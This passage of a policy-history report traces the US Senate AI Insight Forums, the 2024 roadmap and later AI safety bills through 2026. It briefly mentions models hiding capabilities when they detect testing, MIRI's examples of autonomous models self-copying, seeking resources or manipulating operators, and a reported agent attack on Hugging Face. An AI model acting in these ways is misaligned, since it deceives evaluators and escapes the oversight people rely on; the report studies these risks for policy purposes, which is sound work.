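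*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Melissa Hopkins, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, liked the focus on specific capabilities because it avoided stand-ins such as computing power. But the hosts wanted committees to look at "proxy metrics" for the time being where tests cannot measure a capability well enough, and computing power is the obvious candidate.

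The approach depends on the quality of the tests, and Mowshowitz listed more than a dozen ways a test could miss a dangerous ability. For example, a user might find a better way to phrase the request, or the model might recognize that it was being tested and hide what it could do. He also noticed that the hosts treated release as the start of the danger. He thought this was true of 2024's models but might not stay true. By July 2026 it no longer was, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

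The rest of the chapter lists work for committees. They should support standards for commercial audits and better testing methods, including "red-teaming", in which people attack a system to find its faults. They should study the differences between open and closed models, and consider a center through which companies and the government could share information about AI risks. They should also account for short-, medium- and long-term risks.

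The hosts asked for a framework that specifies when requiring companies to test models before release would be justified. A committee would have to develop the framework, write a bill based on it and get the bill through both houses before any company had to test its models.

### What committees should find out about AGI

The passage on AGI is in the national security chapter, directly before a recommendation about space debris. The hosts acknowledged great uncertainty about whether general-purpose systems will reach AGI, and noted that people do not agree on what AGI is. They asked "the relevant committees", without naming any, to do three things:

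1. define AGI better, in consultation with experts
2. assess both the likelihood that somebody develops it and "the magnitude of the risks" if they do
3. develop a policy framework based on that assessment

The second task is close to a sensible version of Schumer's question, because it separates the chance of AGI from the danger if somebody builds it. But "magnitude" is vague. It could mean how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. The roadmap also sets no deadline. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorts the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study, and puts this one under further study.

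Two other proposals in this chapter go further than anything in the chapter on risk. The hosts asked for a framework to decide when, if ever, the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems. They also wanted committees to work out when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear secrets. Both proposals concern a foreign power obtaining American AI. No recommendation mentions people losing control of an AI system, the outcome Bourgon, Bengio and Russell feared most.

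### What became of the eighth forum's arguments

The roadmap gives no p(doom) or other probability of catastrophe, and it never uses the word "extinction." "Doomsday scenarios" appears twice, in the introduction and in the summary of the eighth forum. Mowshowitz found "existential" and "catastrophic" once each, both in the appendix. Roll Call reported that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks. That is true of the word, but the senators presumably had extinction in mind when they wrote of doomsday.

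The summary of the eighth forum is one paragraph long. The hosts wrote that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern", with some very optimistic and others quite worried about severe harm. That is accurate, but a committee reading it would not learn that estimates of the risk ranged from one in 10 million to double-digit percentages, how any of the feared disasters would happen, or why the skeptics thought they wouldn't.

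The roadmap did keep one argument. According to the summary, several unnamed participants said that work on short-term harms would build the infrastructure for dealing with long-term ones. Haven had made this argument in her written statement.

The table compares the participants' main proposals with the closest passage in the roadmap. "Adopted" means only that the hosts recommended something similar.

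| Proposal | Who made it | Closest passage in the roadmap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | Russell, Bengio | Voluntary testing to industry standards; a framework for when to require tests | Softened |
| License to develop the most advanced AI | Bourgon | None | Absent |
| Off-switch for regulators | Bengio, Russell | None | Absent |
| Registry of advanced chips | Bourgon | A study of security mechanisms built into chips, but no registry | Absent |
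| Coalition that builds no smarter-than-human AI until it is safe | Bourgon | Agreements on AI with allies, with no limit on what anyone builds | Absent |
| Nonprofit laboratories in several democracies | Bengio | International research institutes with allies, but not as a defense against rogue AI | Softened |
| Measuring how AI affects biological threats | Titus, Casagrande | Money to assess biological and other threats that AI makes worse | Adopted |
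| Center to monitor Chinese AI through public sources | Hannas and Chang | Continued monitoring of adversaries' AI, including AGI, by intelligence agencies | Softened |
| Institute to define AGI and test for it | Omaar | Committees define AGI and assess its risks | Softened |
| Enforceable rules for AI already in use | Haven | Case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, "if necessary" | Softened |
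| No restrictions on open models | Casado, Ng | A study of open and closed release | Softened |

Proposals that needed only research or money fared best in the roadmap, and those that would have let the government stop a company fared worst. This suited Ng and Casado, who had opposed rules on the models themselves. But they did not get everything they wanted, because export controls or classification would prevent anyone from publishing the most powerful models for public download.

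### Praise from industry, anger from civil rights groups

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected the first reactions. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was glad to find neither "AI scaremongering" nor a call for one agency to regulate all AI. Roll Call reported that BSA, which represents Microsoft and other software companies, welcomed both the focus on innovation and the hosts' support for a federal privacy law.

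Two participants in the eighth forum disagreed about the roadmap. Omaar thought the hosts had learned from Europe's mistake of regulating too strictly, and wanted Congress to do more to get businesses and agencies using AI. Haven called the roadmap "a warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to consider or explore.

Most civil society groups agreed with Haven. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the hosts acknowledged only that "some have concerns" about AI affecting some groups worse than others, even though organizations had given them evidence of discrimination at several forums. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the nine forums a "stalling tactic". They wanted to require companies to show that products are safe before releasing them, as Russell and Bengio had for quite different reasons.

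On 20 May, thirteen groups published a reply, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which they called a "shadow report". Counting signatories, more than 50 organizations and individual advocates backed it, according to EPIC (2024), a privacy group that contributed to it. The groups argued that the closed process had favored industry and that Congress already had plenty of evidence to act on. They linked to 206 sources and asked for enforceable laws in eleven areas, which include racial justice, immigration, labor, competition and climate change, but not loss of control or extinction.

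Some of their criticism goes too far. They wrote that the hosts had pledged $32 billion, which four senators have no power to do, and that the environment had been "entirely left out". The hosts did ask for regular figures on data centers' energy use, though they were mainly worried about costs and competition with China. The complaint about enforcement is much stronger, because the roadmap doesn't commit anyone to new rules for AI companies.

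### Was doomsday in the roadmap or not?

People concerned about extreme risk disagreed on how to interpret the roadmap. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) applauded the hosts and was pleased that they had recognized the risks from AGI, but wrote that the United States was far behind Europe and urgently needed actual regulation.

Mowshowitz counted eight important safety ideas in the roadmap, including testing before release, export controls, chip security and the inquiry into AGI, and concluded that it was "[a]t bare minimum" not a loss. He guessed that the hosts disagreed about existential risk, and that someone who took it seriously got the policies included but a skeptic kept out the explanation for them. His list is generous. For example, it includes "requiring" safety tests, when the hosts had asked only for a framework for deciding when to require them. He admitted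 as much, describing the whole document as encouragement for somebody else to consider doing something.

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found the same ideas in the roadmap and disliked them. He told Miller and Hendrix that export controls and nuclear-style secrecy were responses to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". Yet Mowshowitz reported that Tyler Cowen, an economist who had taken part in the second forum, cited the roadmap as a sign that the AI safety movement was finished. Mowshowitz also reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, was happy that it did not mention existential risk by name. Mittelsteadt and Mowshowitz probably read the roadmap more accurately, because a rule that treats advanced AI like a nuclear secret makes little sense unless AI could become extremely dangerous.

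### The hosts' defense

Schumer answered the critics by telling the Senate, "It's the committees that do the legislating." He wanted committee leaders to use the roadmap as a foundation. He had promised the same in June and September 2023, so nobody should have expected a finished bill. But he then raised hopes at the end of the last forum, when he spoke of drafting "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation", as Lazzaro reported. In May 2024 he said senators would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", according to Miller and colleagues.

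Rumman Chowdhury, who took part in the first forum, offered the roadmap some support, telling Roll Call that it was "a guidance document" and that a group like this was unlikely to advance specific legislation in an election year. But she thought the senators should have dealt with more specific problems, such as AI in criminal justice.

The defense explains why the hosts did not write laws, but not why their advice on risk is so vague. In other chapters they named bills they supported, including one to give researchers access to computing power and another to track how automation affects jobs. They named none in the chapter on AI risks. The most likely reason is that they had set out to list areas of consensus, and after the eighth forum there was little consensus on risk beyond the need for more research.

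Young had described another purpose earlier in 2024, in his conversation with Casado, which Casado's firm, a16z, published. He said the forums had helped to "keep certain colleagues honest" who might have been ready to regulate aggressively, and that senators had come to favor a light touch. At least one host, then, counted slowing some regulation among the forums' successes. This does not prove the charge of stalling, since Young also expected bills that year and for years to come. Schumer told the Senate that he hoped to pass legislation by the end of 2024.

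## Which later bills carry traces of the forums?

No general AI safety law came out of the forums. Congress enacted some military measures that the four hosts wanted, but Rounds had proposed at least one of them before the first forum. The bills closest to what Bengio, Bourgon and Russell asked for at the eighth forum came from senators who had not hosted it, and none has become law.

### A test for influence

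A bill that followed the forums did not necessarily come from them. The evidence of a connection can have three strengths:

- *Cited*: the bill or its sponsors name the forums as a source.
- *Host-backed*: one of the four hosts sponsors the bill, and it repeats something a participant proposed.
- *Similar*: the bill came later and resembles a proposal from the forums, but nothing else connects them.

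A bill introduced before the forums counts as *earlier*, even if it resembles what was discussed there. If senators introduced a bill while the forums were running, only the sessions already held could have influenced it.

A bill's similarity to a forum proposal is weak evidence that the forums influenced it, because participants made proposals on almost every part of AI policy. If a bill shaped by the forums were certain to resemble one of those proposals, and a bill written without any knowledge of the forums had an 80% chance of resembling one, a resemblance would multiply the odds of influence by only 1/0.8, or 1.25.

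The test can also miss influence, and Rounds more or less planned for that. He told reporters in December 2023 to "forget about the pride of ownership", according to Axios. The hosts would give their ideas to the committees, and then "we can grin and say we had a part in that". A committee's bill could therefore have started with one of the hosts without showing it.

The table shows the test's results for the main Senate measures through 2025. Bills from 2023 and 2024 died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, unless otherwise noted in the last column.

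| Measure | Date | Sponsors | What it would do | Grade | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Bug Bounty Act, S. 2502 | By 27 July 2023 | Rounds | Have the Pentagon invite outsiders to find flaws in its AI | Earlier | Similar program in the defense act for fiscal 2024 |
| CREATE AI Act, S. 2714 | 27 July 2023 | Heinrich, Young, Booker, Rounds | Set up a national AI research resource | Earlier | Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 |
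| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, S. 2770 | 12 September 2023 | Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons, Collins | Ban deceptive AI-made images and recordings of federal candidates | Earlier | Rules Committee approved it in May 2024 |
| AI Advancement Act, S. 3050 | 17 October 2023 | All four hosts | Bug bounties, studies of military AI, a report on AI in finance | Earlier, at least in part | Two military parts became law in the defense act for fiscal 2024 |
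| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312 | 15 November 2023 | Thune, Klobuchar and six others | Set standards and reporting duties for higher-risk AI | Similar | No vote in the full Senate |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act, S. 3875 | March 2024 | Klobuchar, Murkowski | Require disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI | Similar | Rules Committee approved it in May 2024 |
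| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, S. 3897 | March 2024 | Klobuchar, Collins | Give election offices voluntary guidelines | Similar | Rules Committee approved it in May 2024 |
| Framework on extreme risks (no bill number) | April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Oversee the most powerful models to prevent their use for weapons and cyberattacks | Similar, and sent to the hosts | Led to S. 5616 |
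| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | April 2024 | Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn | Give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law | Host-backed | Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act, S. 4875 | July 2024; draft from October 2023 | Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis | Give people a federal right over copies of their voice and likeness | Earlier than the forum that discussed it | Reintroduced in 2025 |
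| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 | December 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Create an office to review the most powerful models | Similar | Died within weeks |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Require federal testing before companies deploy advanced AI | Similar | Not enacted |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | December 2025 | Part of the defense act for fiscal 2026 | Have the Pentagon prepare for more advanced AI, including AGI | Similar | Law |

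None of these has a confirmed *cited* grade. Only the Future of AI Innovation Act is clearly *host-backed*.

### The hosts' own bill

All four hosts sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Advancement Act of 2023* (2023). They introduced it a week before the second forum, so only the first of the nine forums could have influenced it. The bill called for financial regulators to report on gaps in their knowledge of AI, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023). It also called for the Defense Department to study the weaknesses of AI in military applications and to report on data sharing.

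Another part would have created "bug bounty" programs, which reward outside hackers for reporting flaws. Mintz's *AI Legislation* lists a separate bill that Rounds already had for this, S. 2502. He must have introduced it by 27 July 2023, about seven weeks before the first forum, because the Senate numbers its bills in order and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) gives that date for S. 2714.

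The hosts' bill never got out of committee, but the defense act for fiscal 2024 included an AI bug bounty program and a study of vulnerabilities in military AI. Congress passes a defense act every year, and senators often add measures to it that would be hard to pass alone. Axios reported on 6 December 2023 that Congress would probably release the act's text that night. The eighth and ninth forums took place that day, too late to have much effect on the text. Rounds said the act would not be enough and that Congress would have to make AI "part of the focus" every year.

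The CREATE AI Act, which three of the hosts sponsored, is also older than the forums. The hosts endorsed it in the roadmap, but they had wanted it before they heard from any participants.

### Bills that went into the forums

The NO FAKES Act may instead have influenced the forums. Four senators released a draft in October 2023, and participants in the seventh forum argued about it the following month. According to Miller, the actors' union endorsed the protections in the draft, while the film studios' association was already negotiating with the sponsors' staff for stronger protection of free speech.

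Senators had also begun working on AI in elections before the forums started. The day before the first forum, Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI content about candidates. She introduced two narrower bills in March 2024. The fifth forum, where participants discussed labels and the needs of election officials, could have influenced these later bills, but Klobuchar was already working on the subject.

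The Rules Committee approved all three bills on 15 May 2024, the day the hosts published their roadmap, so the roadmap cannot have prompted the committee to act. In July, Klobuchar tried to pass the ban and the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and a Republican objected.

Klobuchar also joined John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, in introducing the broader S. 3312 a week after the sixth forum. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) lists Tammy Baldwin among the bill's sponsors. Baldwin attended part of the eighth forum, but she had backed the bill three weeks earlier.

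### The best case for a trace

Young was one of four sponsors of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. The Commerce Department had set up the institute to test advanced models, so a later administration could change or close it. At the eighth forum, Bourgon had asked for companies to report dangerous capabilities to the institute. Ng, who disagreed with Bourgon on most other issues, wanted more money for the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

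The connection is still fairly loose. The institute existed before the eighth forum, and senators could have wanted to protect it without hearing from anyone there. Maria Cantwell, the lead sponsor, chaired the committee responsible for the Commerce Department. The bill also relied on voluntary cooperation, so it did not give the institute the emergency power to stop development that Bourgon had wanted. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

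### Romney's framework and MIRI's reply

In April 2024, senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework to stop people from using powerful AI for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. They addressed a letter about it to the four hosts, which connects it to the hosts' work but doesn't show that the forums inspired it. King had attended part of the seventh forum. The framework would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. At the eighth forum, Ng had criticized using the amount of computation to measure risk.

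Bourgon's institute, MIRI, responded on 17 May with five pages of comments to Romney's office (MIRI, 2024). The first paragraph cites Bourgon's written statement for the eighth forum. MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" but wanted it to cover "model autonomy", the risk that an AI system behaves dangerously even when its user means well. For example, a model might launch a cyberattack to gain resources, copy itself to another computer, or manipulate the people operating it.

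According to the comments, this needs different tests. Experts test for misuse by listing the most dangerous things someone might do and checking whether the model helps with them, but testing for autonomy requires finding out everything the model can do, including things nobody has thought to ask for. MIRI admitted that nobody knew how to do this well, and argued that this was a reason to start the research early.

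MIRI made five further requests:

- Developers should test models during training as well as before release, because a model that acts on its own could do harm inside the company.
- Security rules should stop a model from copying itself out, as well as stopping thieves from getting in.
- Outside auditors should check both safety and security.
- Regulators should assume that anyone can remove the safety training from a model whose weights are public.
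- The computing threshold should fall over time.

The last request follows from a trend. MIRI cited research that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. A threshold that kept up with this would be

10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/8)

operations after *t* months. After two years it would be 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the original. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, a developer could by then build an equally capable model and avoid the rules.

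The attack on Hugging Face supports the request for testing during development and shows that MIRI was right about the danger, but it doesn't show that the senators had listened.

The comments show a participant carrying an argument from the forum to the senators behind a later proposal. They can't show that the forum influenced the framework, because Romney and his colleagues had published it a month earlier. The comments could have influenced later legislation, but Romney's bill of December 2024 still concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, so MIRI's main request had apparently failed. Even if the senators had added model autonomy, they could have taken the idea from Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, which MIRI cited.

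Romney's bill proposed a Commerce Department office with power over the most advanced models, similar to the licensing office Bourgon had wanted. Romney introduced it weeks before he retired, too late for any committee to consider it.

### Hawley, Blumenthal and the Pentagon

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes much closer to the fears raised at the eighth forum. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to a testing program at the Energy Department before deployment, and the tests would cover loss of control. Companies that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Russell and Bengio had asked for something similar in 2023.

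There is good evidence here of a route other than the forums. Russell and Bengio had testified to Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, when Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened that hearing by asking for transparency about the limits of AI models and for an agency with "real enforcement power", according to *partial transcript of recent senate hearing discussing ai x*. In early September, before the first forum, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced AI. They had publicly heard from two of the eighth forum's most worried participants months before it met, and Hawley had been one of the forums' harshest critics.

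The defense act for fiscal 2026 set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of AGI, propose policies for using it and limiting its risks, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. In the roadmap, the hosts had asked Senate committees for much the same work on AGI. Rounds sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which helps write the defense act, so he was well placed to pass the idea on. But the act's text doesn't show who wrote each section, and a Pentagon worried about China had its own reasons to study AGI. The steering committee also covers only military policy.

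### The bills of 2026

Proposals from 2026 resemble those made at the eighth forum more closely than anything Congress considered in 2024 did. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several of the 2026 proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main idea | Closest proposal from the forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Audits; the commerce secretary could suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Bourgon's emergency power for the AI Safety Institute |
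| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Developers must keep a way to suspend or shut down advanced systems | The off-switch that Bengio and Russell wanted regulators to have |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | A permanent ban on developing or deploying it | Tegmark's refusal to license uncontrollable AI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | Federal guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents | Bengio's controls to detect self-replication |

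All four bills are only *similar*, because no forum host sponsors any of them. The attack on Hugging Face is a more obvious cause. WLRN reports that lawmakers proposed bills particularly after the attack, and Gottheimer and Lawler cited it themselves. By this test, their bill carries a *cited* trace of the attack and a much weaker trace of the forums.

The most important Senate talks grew out of the bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023. Thune had since become majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, joined them. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They also considered letting the secretary send government auditors to test products.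 Requiring proof from developers would put much of the burden on them, as Russell and Bengio had wanted, though "reasonable steps" is a lower standard than proof that a system is safe.

The negotiators also discussed asking federal courts to block unsafe models and stopping states from enforcing some of their own rules. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by late September.

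After Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only weaker state laws and would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes.

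### Asking for the number again

The clearest later case of a legislator asking for a probability of catastrophe comes from the New York City Council, not Congress. At a hearing on 5 October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin told a panel from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, "We want to hear how each of you quantify the risk" in the worst case. Dugan reported the exchange in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

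OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and added that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was remotely acceptable. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the other companies could not say how big the risk was either. But Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, thought humanity would more likely than not lose control on the current path, and that this could end in extinction.

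Dwyer's answer is close to that of Bourgon, who in 2023 called the risk unacceptable whether it was a coin flip or Russian roulette. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* reports that Dwyer also told the council that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin had at least specified the worst case, but she set no date and did not say what would count as a catastrophe. The hearing was public, so anyone can check who said what, which is not possible for the round of answers Schumer heard.

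Members of Congress discussed extinction again. A House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 "took a turn toward the existential", according to Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), though the worries it describes include chatbots handling government data and AI-made pornography. In September, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger made public his p(doom) estimate of more than 10%, which reached Congress although no legislator had asked for it. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* links his warning and Coxon's to growing demands from both parties for new rules.

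Bernie Sanders then arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) announced the guests beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Tegmark had also spoken at the second forum in 2023.

Russell was also still making his case in December 2026. He told AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), that the companies themselves say there is a good chance that superintelligence would end human life, and he compared this to Russian roulette. Three years earlier, he had refused to treat doom as a probability. He probably meant the comparison to show how reckless the companies are, not to give his own estimate.

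### Why so little became law

By October 2026, Congress still had not passed a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That is true of a general AI safety law, but Congress has passed narrower measures, including the defense provisions and the 2025 Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images made with AI. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* found "little follow up" to the hosts' 2024 roadmap.

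Most bills fail anyway. Only about 2% become law in a typical recent Congress. The table of Senate measures includes ten numbered bills from 2023 and 2024. If each had an independent 2% chance, the probability that all ten would fail is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. The result therefore needs little special explanation, except that the majority leader had made AI a priority and should have been able to improve the odds.

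In November 2026, John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI and complained of too little progress since the forums. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Rivalry between committees is one possible reason for the lack of progress he described. Cruz said of the proposal that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, who was about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

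In May 2024, the Rules Committee approved the election bills, and on 31 July the Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bills then stalled before a vote in the full Senate, where Schumer controlled the schedule until January 2025. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report that he blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The Republican objection to the election bills lends his claim some support, but those bills were only part of the agenda.

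The 2024 election left little time for legislation that autumn, and its result changed the politics. Trump revoked Biden's executive order soon after taking office, and Republicans in Congress concentrated on innovation. When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2025, the talk was mostly about building AI faster. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford pointing out that Altman had proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI when he testified during Biden's presidency. But the election can explain a delay of some months better than three years without a law.

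Industry lobbying surely matters too, but it sometimes favors regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, and Altman agreed with Anthropic's chief executive that the industry should slow down. Anthropic then circulated a draft bill that would let the government ask a judge to block a model if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would override some state laws, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Congress did not act even when leading companies asked it to, so their lobbying may now affect a law's content more than its chances of passing.

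Hickok and Rotenberg blame the closed meetings. They had written to Schumer in June 2023 asking for public ones, and they argue that without open hearings, the press and the public could not understand the proposals or the need to act. They have a point about 2023 and 2024, when few voters would have noticed a stalled AI bill. But by September 2026 the dangers were front-page news, 64% of Americans told AP's pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and the Senate talks still stalled.

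Real disagreement seems the best explanation, because it lasted through changes of president, Senate majority and public mood. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators differed over how far a law should go. Democrats are split between Sanders's ban and narrower steps such as safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Lawmakers also have not settled whether a federal law should override state laws. Trump, who has said that existing powers are enough, can veto any bill.

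The participants in the eighth forum had disagreed about much the same things, so the hosts wrote down what everyone could accept. The resulting list covered studies and spending but left the hard choices to committees that were no closer to agreement.

Schumer may get another chance to pass AI legislation. Democrats re-elected him as their leader on 1 December 2026, and from January they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. His spokeswoman said they were working on "comprehensive legislation" to deal with the serious risks of AI.
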